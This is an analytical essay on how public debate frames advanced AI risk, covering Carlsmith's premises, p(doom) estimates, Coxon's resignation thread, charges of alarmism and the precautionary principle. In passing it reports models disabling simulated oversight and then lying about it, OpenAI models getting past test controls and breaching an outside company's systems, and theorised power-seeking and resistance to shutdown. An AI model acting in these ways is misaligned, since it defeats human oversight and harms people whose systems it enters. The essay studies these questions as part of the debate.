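# How public debate frames advanced AI risk: alarmism, hazard analysis and the doom label

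## What the argument is about and what its terms mean

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that AI systems more capable than today's will cause very large harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". For decades afterwards, mostly specialists discussed the subject, but since 2023 governments, newspapers and the companies that build the systems have joined them. People disagree about whether the danger is real and, almost as sharply, about how to discuss it. Someone who expects a catastrophe can raise a public alarm, ask for restraint until someone shows that the technology is safe, or list the ways a system could fail, as an engineer would for an aircraft.

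### The core argument

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would go far beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the case for worry as a chain of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives each premise a label and then attacks the chain. In plain words it runs:

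1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and can plan and act on their own.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building systems whose aims match their makers' intentions will be much harder than building systems whose aims do not match but which still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the mismatched systems will seek power over people, with serious effects.
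5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith made each claim conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Modest disagreements about each claim can therefore produce very different totals, even between people who accept the same chain of claims. Someone who gives every claim an 80% chance gets a total of about 26%, while someone who gives every claim 50% gets less than 2%. Carlsmith's own rough estimate in 2022 was about 5% by 2070.

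The premise about mismatched aims needs the most explaining. Engineers train a modern AI model on data and reward rather than writing its aims line by line, and the reward may be a poor stand-in for what they want. The usual illustration is King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold and could then no longer eat. A model can also draw the wrong lesson from a sound reward. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

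The usual explanation for why such a system would seek power is "instrumental convergence", the idea that whatever a system's final goal, it will do better if it keeps running and has more resources. This means it could seek power without malice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the small-scale example of agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, which learned to grab movable blocks and lock them into barriers, though nobody had told them to control the blocks. The same reasoning is supposed to explain why a capable system would be hard to correct, since its makers could defeat its goal by switching it off or changing it.

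Thorstad thinks the argument fails at this step. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. It is easy to show that power is useful to many agents, but the argument depends on the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish this claim. He adds that language models understand human morality rather well. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for the right reasons.

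The point about the bank seems too human only if one assumes that machines will lack competing values, which is what the two sides dispute. The tumour question carries less weight, because a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what it will do with tools and a task. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory cases in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Those cases also have a weakness, because the researchers had told the models to reach a goal "at all costs".

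The bank comparison works only if machines will have competing values like the ones that restrain Thorstad, and the two sides disagree about whether they will.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control, without settling the matter. A system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Some experts find extinction plausible, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 the same team judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but their evidence stopped in December 2025, before AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests in summer 2026.

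### Loss of control, misuse and present harms

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides scenarios of human extinction into those in which nobody intends to kill and those in which a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself does.

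The distinction affects which remedies work. Restricting outside access to a model may stop someone who wants to use it to poison people, but it does little about a model that its own developer cannot control.

Present harms can be identified without a forecast. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists AI-generated child sexual abuse material and chatbots that flatter users' beliefs, which has been linked to documented deaths. Biased decisions in policing and hiring are also present harms. Job loss is harder to classify because Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in early studies from Denmark and the United States, but some signs of falling demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The UN panel discusses present harms and possible catastrophe together, and warns that reliable methods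 for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

Swoboda and colleagues criticize writers on both sides for using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" loosely, and would reserve "existential" for extinction. This report uses the broader and more common meaning, which also covers permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future.

### Hazard and risk

Worn brakes on a car are a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. They do no harm on an empty, level road, but they cause a crash on a steep hill behind a stopped lorry. Risk also includes how likely the crash is (its probability) and how bad it would be (its severity). If the brakes create a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a crash that costs £20,000, the expected loss is £20 a year. The owner can remove the hazard by replacing the brakes, lower the probability by driving less, or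 reduce the severity by wearing a seat belt.

An AI agent that has a working password to a system outside its task is a hazard in the same sense, even if it never uses the password. But nobody can calculate the risk of large-scale loss of control by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, because the likelihood is unknown. Bengio and colleagues call it a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

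"p(doom)" is a person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, while Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. These are estimates of different outcomes, so they can't be used to rank the two men by pessimism. An engineer also couldn't use either figure to decide what to fix.

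### Framing

The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable. People can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In his example, American journalists during the cold war presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

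A frame can change people's choices without containing anything false. Entman recounts an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the certain option as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. When they described the same option as 400 deaths, 22% did.

Three framings dominate warnings about AI: alarm, precaution and hazard analysis. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, expressed alarm when he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, argued for precaution in a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause giant AI experiments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is closer to hazard analysis. It examines conditions, pathways and means of prevention,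 and treats whether AI will hate humanity as "the wrong question".

| | Alarm | Precaution | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A catastrophe may be close | Nobody can rule out a grave harm | Particular system states can lead to a loss |
| Cause | Companies are racing | Development outruns the evidence | Safeguards are missing or weak |
| Moral judgement | The builders are reckless with other people's lives | Those who create the danger should show that it is acceptable | Often none |
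| Remedy | Public pressure to stop or change course | Restraint until better evidence arrives | Redesign, barriers, tests and monitoring |

Real texts mix these, and Entman notes that a frame need not perform all four functions. Its omissions can matter as much as its content. For example, an alarm may not explain how the disaster would happen, and a list of faulty safeguards may not address whether anyone should build the system.

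### Who is arguing

In an early classification of the camps, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders called them doomsayers, reformers and warriors. "Doomsayer" implies a judgment of the people it describes, so plainer descriptions are better.

People who warn of catastrophe include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, as well as staff at AI companies. Their opponents often call them "doomers". This group agrees more about the danger than about what to do about it. Some want a ban on superintelligence, while others keep working on it in the hope of making it safe.

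Some critics, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of this. California's governor, for instance, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, but readers can easily check the legislative record.

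Sceptics about the technology doubt that AI will become capable enough to threaten anyone soon. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) took this view, finding "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of a normal human technician. That claim has held up poorly, since by October 2026 Rendall and colleagues could point to the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering. Thorstad's objection holds up better because it concerns the goals capable systems would have.

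Advocates of fast development worry more about coming second. In Donald Trump's words, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants actions that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Rendall and colleagues reply that a race would make loss of control more likely by pushing competitors to cut corners on safety.

AI companies take different positions in this debate. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models and employs people who say publicly that such models could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta is in the same business but argues for developing AI quickly.

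### From 2014 to September 2026

- In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, an influential book-length account of how a machine more intelligent than people could escape their control.
- In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for an AI Safety Summit and set in motion the *International AI Safety Report*.
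- In February 2025, at the next summit but one, in Paris, policymakers moved away from existential risk, a change that Brookings welcomed.
- In July 2026, as Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, recounts, OpenAI models got around the controls on a cybersecurity test and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up.
- In September 2026 Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, and the argument reached a public that had mostly never heard of p(doom).

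## Public warnings of catastrophe and the charge of alarmism

A public warning about AI usually combines a credible speaker, a vivid outcome, a number or date, and a demand. Alarmism is the charge that a warning is stronger than its evidence allows. Critics can direct it at any of these parts, since a speaker may know less than his job title suggests and a number may have little evidence behind it. The best-known warnings of recent years combine the parts differently, so the charge fits some better than others.

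### A sentence and a book

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI on 30 May 2023. The signatories said that reducing this risk should be "a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement was persuasive almost entirely because of who signed it. It gave no probability or date, didn't explain how AI might kill anyone, and proposed no policy. Someone could sign it in good conscience whether they put the risk at one in a thousand or nine in ten. That makes it hard to call alarmist, but it also gave lawmakers no specific action to take.

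In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say they expect every person on Earth to die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Their argument starts from the fact that engineers don't choose the goals that models acquire in training. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek out energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up at least as far from its makers' intentions, to have no use for people and to win any fight with them. They illustrate this with a story about an invented model, Sable, which escapes from its developer, but caution that real events would go differently. They demand an international ban strict enough that nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips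 of 2024 without outside monitoring.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, thinks the book works as a call to take the risk seriously. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he finds its account of how AI would kill everyone "weak" and unconvincing. He argues that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would still have to kill everybody, and says he has never seen anyone in the book's camp work through this step with any sophistication, or show much sign of knowing how wars go. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone dies, but a much weaker one to the claim that people could permanently lose control, since that wouldn't require the machines to kill everyone.

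### Coxon's thread

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his complaint about each employer. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that staff at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives tone this down for the press.

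Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (getting a model's aims to match its makers' intentions), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, putting the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to develop such a plan. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

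Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon never tells the public what to do about any of this. That is a little unfair, because the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes a post in which Coxon suggested that a fix might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". Still, a possible ban isn't much of a plan, and hardly any of the people who saw the thread work in an AI laboratory.

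| Warning | Speaker | Outcome | Number or date | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement, 2023 | Hundreds of scientists and executives | Extinction | None | Make the risk a global priority |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Two veteran researchers of the problem | Everyone dies | Near-certain, no date | International ban on superintelligence |
| Coxon's thread, 2026 | A researcher leaving Anthropic | AI "could kill us all" | End of the decade | Different conditions, perhaps a temporary ban |
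| Hubinger's reply, 2026 | A current Anthropic team leader | All humans die | Above 10% within a decade | None |

As Marcus rightly notes, someone who worked inside both companies, as Coxon did, can testify to what people there think but has no special knowledge of how the wider world would respond to a dangerous machine. Hubinger's and Marks's replies are limited in the same way. They confirmed that senior people inside Anthropic really hold the belief, which outsiders had reason to doubt, but they offered little new evidence that the belief is true.

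The thread spread much further than earlier ones. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report, wrote that it reached more than 100 million people overnight. That is probably too high, because X counts views and one person can view a thread several times. paddo counted 169 million views by 13 September. Hubinger's reply had 37 million views when Marcus copied it on 10 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives about 6 million for Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

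paddo credits the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's warning for its large audience. Lichtenberg points to the public mood, which had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more or less likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

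Some readers suspected a publicity stunt for Anthropic's coming share sale. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his shares vested.

### How the companies' leaders answered

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately replied to the Associated Press. According to paddo, Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets.

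On 12 September Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that OpenAI's models had attacked outside systems that summer. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access to its work as an employee, and asked first companies in democracies and then governments to coordinate. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), all four of the biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

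Two days later, Altman said the outcomes he most wanted to avoid were humans losing control of AI and a single person, company or country gaining enormous power through it (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). The second fear complicates the remedy, since a body strong enough to stop everyone else from building AI would itself hold a great deal of power.

The leaders largely accepted Coxon's account of the problem but rejected his remedy. Coxon had floated a ban on technical progress of this kind, while Amodei said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo reports that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and interprets the remark as a way of staying in control. That may be too cynical, since letting in evaluators is a real concession. But readers who took "AI's leaders agree"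 to mean that the leaders would stop misunderstood them. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

### Where p(doom) figures come from

Hubinger's 10%, like nearly every published p(doom), is a personal judgement by someone who has thought about the subject for a long time, not a calculated figure. Speakers also estimate different outcomes, which can be very broad. Amodei's 25%, as The Washington Times (2026) describes it, includes severe job disruption and dangerous misuse. Many speakers, unlike Hubinger, give no deadline.

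People outside the field hear p(doom) figures differently from those inside it. According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI lab for being very unsure about an unprecedented technology, but a passenger who heard the same number from Boeing's head of safety before take-off would get off the plane.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022. Nolan cites the typical answers, which were 5% for extinction or something similarly severe and 10% when the question was about losing control. She calls the 10% close to Hubinger's estimate, but his estimate covers ten years and the question about control had no deadline. He therefore appears to be a good deal more worried than the typical respondent.

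Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the exercise in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 1,300 of them answered a question about the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to about 16%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

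A different group in that survey answered the same question with an added condition, that the cause would be human inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, double the 5% given without the condition. Yet the probability with the condition can't be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Presumably the added phrase brought a particular story to mind, and the story felt likely. If one phrase can double the answer, neither figure deserves much trust as a measurement.

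Skilled forecasters disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that it would happen by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on ordinary questions about world events, gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months but barely changed their estimates. The superforecasters have since lost some authority on AI, because they gave only about a 2% chance that a model would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did that July. But they may still be right that AI won't kill everyone, even if they underestimated how fast it would improve.

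Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the reasoning for expecting advanced AI to seek power. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried seek them out.

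### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify one. An insurer counts past cases, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no class of past events plainly resembles one. An engineer or astronomer can use a tested theory, for example to predict an asteroid's orbit, but nobody has such a theory of superintelligence. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling put into numbers.

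They also argue that a good record on ordinary forecasts is little evidence of accuracy on rare ones. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). On average, a mistaken probability adds a penalty equal to the square of the error. Someone who says 55% when the true probability is 50% gets an extra penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is 0.1% overstates the danger tenfold, but the extra penalty is only 0.009², or about 0.00008, roughly a thirtieth as large. A person could therefore exaggerate every rare danger for years and still win forecasting prizes.

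The usual reply to people who refuse to put a number on the risk is that they still act on an implicit estimate. A government that does nothing has treated the risk as small, even if nobody wrote down a figure. Words can also hide more disagreement than numbers do. In the 1950s the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had all approved, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

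I think Kent's story supports stating numbers but not basing a law on them. A stated number shows where two people disagree. But to justify a costly ban by expected deaths, a government would need to know whether the risk is nearer 0.4% or 10%, and nobody does. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across the whole range of estimates, including the very low ones. The weakness of that advice is that it rules out expensive measures that would make sense only if the high estimates were right.

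Amodei (2026) raises a separate objection that applies even to honest estimates. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A single p(doom) combines the speaker's view of how dangerous the technology is with their view of how well people will handle it. Someone who estimates 2% because they expect strict laws may want those laws more than someone who estimates 20% and has given up on them. Conditional estimates avoid this problem because readers can see what would change the speaker's mind. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that September, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently.

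### A test of alarmism

A warning may be alarmist if it goes beyond its evidence, if nothing could refute it, or if the speaker does not admit how unsure they are. Being frightening does not by itself make a warning alarmist, since accurate warnings can frighten people too.

The 2023 statement claims so little that its evidence easily supports it, but little could refute it. Coxon is strongest when he reports what colleagues believe, because other people could check that and some confirmed it. His claim about the end of the decade is weaker because he said only what "could" happen, so it would not be refuted if everyone were alive in 2030. Hubinger is open about his uncertainty and gives his 10% a deadline, but he didn't show how he reached the number. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would win, yet they are almost certain of the result,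 and this is where their book goes furthest beyond its evidence. An analogy with evolution can show that trained systems may end up with strange aims, but not that every superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone.

Surviving the decade would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's figure. Someone might start out thinking that the true risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Survival would be 90% likely on the first view and 99% likely on the second, so if humanity survives, their confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to about 48%. Anyone who wants evidence before it is too late has to test smaller predictions along the way.

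Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they can't find those smaller predictions. They think Yudkowsky and Soares rely on stories and analogies, and set aside evidence of how existing models behave on the grounds that everything will change once a model becomes powerful enough. They object that this makes good behaviour by current models count for nothing, and that the decisive test would come only when nobody was left to judge the result. The three run Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI systems meant to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but that doesn't weaken their argument.

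Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that some outcomes are easier to predict than the path to them. An amateur playing a top chess program can't foresee its moves but can be confident of losing. People know this because they have watched strong programs beat amateurs thousands of times, but no one has watched a superintelligence compete against humanity. The comparison shows that it can be reasonable to predict an outcome without knowing the path to it, but it doesn't establish that their prediction about superintelligence is reasonable.

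The complaint also doesn't fit every warning. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Testers can check by September 2027 whether models have that capability, without waiting for an attack. If the models plainly lack it, he was wrong. More warnings should be testable in this way, and ideally they should state which results would lower the speaker's estimate. Otherwise supporters can count misbehaving models as confirmation and dismiss obedient ones as not yet capable enough to misbehave. Optimists should do the same, because "we will fix problems as they come up" is just as hard to test in advance for a system nobody has built.

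### Failed prophecies and "technopanics"

In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares warnings about AI with the population scares of half a century ago. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass famine in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added a computer simulation in which growth ended in collapse. Both books, like the warnings about AI, extend an exponential curve until it ends in disaster for everyone. Recht thinks the computing adds "illusory objectivity" because charts make a guess look like a finding, and people without technical training are then shut out of a decision that affects them.

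The comparison between AI warnings and past failed prophecies is strongest in the case of Ehrlich, who was wrong about the famines. *The Limits to Growth* is a weaker example because most of its scenarios put the collapse well into the twenty-first century, so it is too early to judge them. AI trends have also behaved differently from food shortages so far, and people who extrapolated AI progress have mostly been more accurate than those who expected it to level off. The doubtful step is the further inference that very capable AI would kill us, which those trends don't measure.

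Recht also calls scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 story about runaway AI, "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. If he is right, his comparison with Ehrlich is weaker, since no industry was spending trillions to bring about a famine. A scenario that powerful companies want to make real deserves more attention, and Recht himself concludes that their desires "should scare us".

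A more general version of the charge goes back to the American policy analyst Adam Thierer. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), he used "technopanic" for an intense public and political reaction to a new technology, especially one that young people use. The panics over comic books and video games are familiar examples. In his account, critics and the press inflate the threat, politicians respond, and people later adapt and wonder why they were worried.

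The pattern of past panics is real, but a list of them leaves out every warning that proved right. Doctors warned about asbestos and leaded petrol for decades before governments acted. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) reviewed 88 cases that critics had cited as needless health or environmental scares. They judged only four to be false alarms that had led to unnecessary regulation. In most of the rest, the danger was real or scientists were still arguing about it. The European Environment Agency, which published the work, is sympathetic to precaution, and a sceptic might classify some cases differently, but many would have to change before "it's usually a panic" became a safe rule. AI developers also warn that their own technology might kill everyone, which comic book publishers never said about comics.

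### What false alarms cost

If a warning is wrong, people may ignore the next one. Some warnings about AI may already have been wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. Amodei now says that the pause proposed that year "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

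The best evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings comes from research on tornadoes. At the time of the research, roughly three in four American tornado warnings ended without a tornado. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with more and fewer false alarms. Where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people than would otherwise be expected. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, even though they had little idea what their county's rate was.

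Hurricanes seem to be different. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, questioned people in South Carolina who had received evacuation orders for two storms in one summer. Neither storm did the damage there that officials had feared, yet few people gave the earlier false alarm as a reason for staying put the next time. Perhaps people see a near miss as luck, since they can tell that the storm was real and hit somewhere else.

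In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested whether stating a probability helps people trust and use warnings. Volunteers repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. More false alarms made them follow the advice modestly less. When the advice included the probability of freezing, they trusted it more and made better decisions. So a speaker who admits uncertainty may lose less trust when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, which is a practical reason to prefer Hubinger's "greater than 10%" to "everyone dies".

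The comparison with storm warnings is imperfect. People get dozens of storm warnings in a lifetime and learn from what follows. Unless the speaker gives a date, there is no clear point at which an extinction warning proves false, and if it proves true, nobody is left to learn from it. The more likely harm is that listeners who tire of such warnings also discount nearer and smaller dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Marcus thinks constant talk of extinction has already made AI's existing harms worse. He also claims that each new scare brings AI companies billions more from investors, but he offers no evidence that the scares, rather than the products, attract the money.

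People who warn of disaster often answer the charge of alarmism by saying that a prevented disaster looks exactly like a false alarm. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored dates with two-digit years. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax, which understandably annoyed those who had done the repairs. But places that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary.

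Without that comparison between the prepared and the unprepared, the reply could excuse any failed prediction. With AI, the comparison will often be possible on a small scale. If a developer fixes a dangerous behaviour in one model, testers can run the unfixed version in isolation and see what it does. No such comparison is possible for extinction, because there is only one planet.

### The charge that alarm incites violence

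In April 2026 someone firebombed Sam Altman's home in the early morning. *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the suspect had repeatedly written that AI could cause human extinction, and that writings attributed to him from months before the attack showed growing fear. A personal blog, *On AI Doom*, adds that he was carrying documents that accused the leading companies of driving humanity towards near-certain extinction. The blog is weaker evidence than a court record, but it agrees with the news report. Fear of extinction seems to have been a large part of the motive. Nobody has shown whether a particular book, post or speech led him to act on that fear.

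The charge of alarmism has force because violence can look like self-defence to someone who thinks a few identifiable people are about to kill everyone. Alarm can make people certain of catastrophe and give them someone to blame. But justifying an attack also requires believing that violence would work and that nothing lawful would, and both beliefs are very doubtful. Burning an executive's house does not stop a company with thousands of staff, let alone its competitors, and it discredits everyone else who wants the company to slow down.

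Critics of Yudkowsky often cite his 2023 essay in *Time*, where he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, as they enforce other treaties, and he has argued against violence by individuals. Frightened readers may miss the important difference between state enforcement and individual violence.

The attack also came five months before Coxon's thread, so the thread can't have caused it. The suspect would not have needed campaigners to frighten him, either. *On AI Doom* points out that his reported beliefs were close to public statements by the industry's own leaders, including Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. If predicting catastrophe amounts to incitement, Altman's remark would count as incitement too.

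American law sets a much narrower standard. Speech loses protection as incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, and none of the warnings described here comes close to meeting that test. A moral duty of care is broader. People who tell millions that a named company may kill their children can expect a few listeners to be unstable. They can say plainly that violence is wrong and would fail, claim no more certainty than they can support, and give frightened people something lawful to do. Forlini's complaint about Coxon has some force on the last point.

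## The precautionary case: acting before there is proof

Supporters of the precautionary argument say that developers should hold back now instead of waiting for proof, because a catastrophe is plausible and nobody can rule it out. They need to show less than someone raising an alarm, who has to convince people that a catastrophe is likely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) warns that the answers to those questions will arrive too late. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, but his point about timing would also hold at 5%.

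### The weak and strong forms

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in 1992, in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against it. A government can still decide that a particular measure costs too much.

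The best-known strong form of the precautionary principle came out of a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes their text, which says that the proponent of a potentially harmful activity, and not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". The proponent must show that the activity is safe enough to allow, which reverses the usual rule that people who want to restrict an activity must show that it is dangerous enough to restrict.

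Most defenders of the precautionary case want developers to prove safety only up to some threshold, though critics sometimes take them to be demanding absolute certainty, which nobody could provide. Defenders often don't say what the threshold is, and a demand for "proof of safety" means little without one.

### Sunstein's objection

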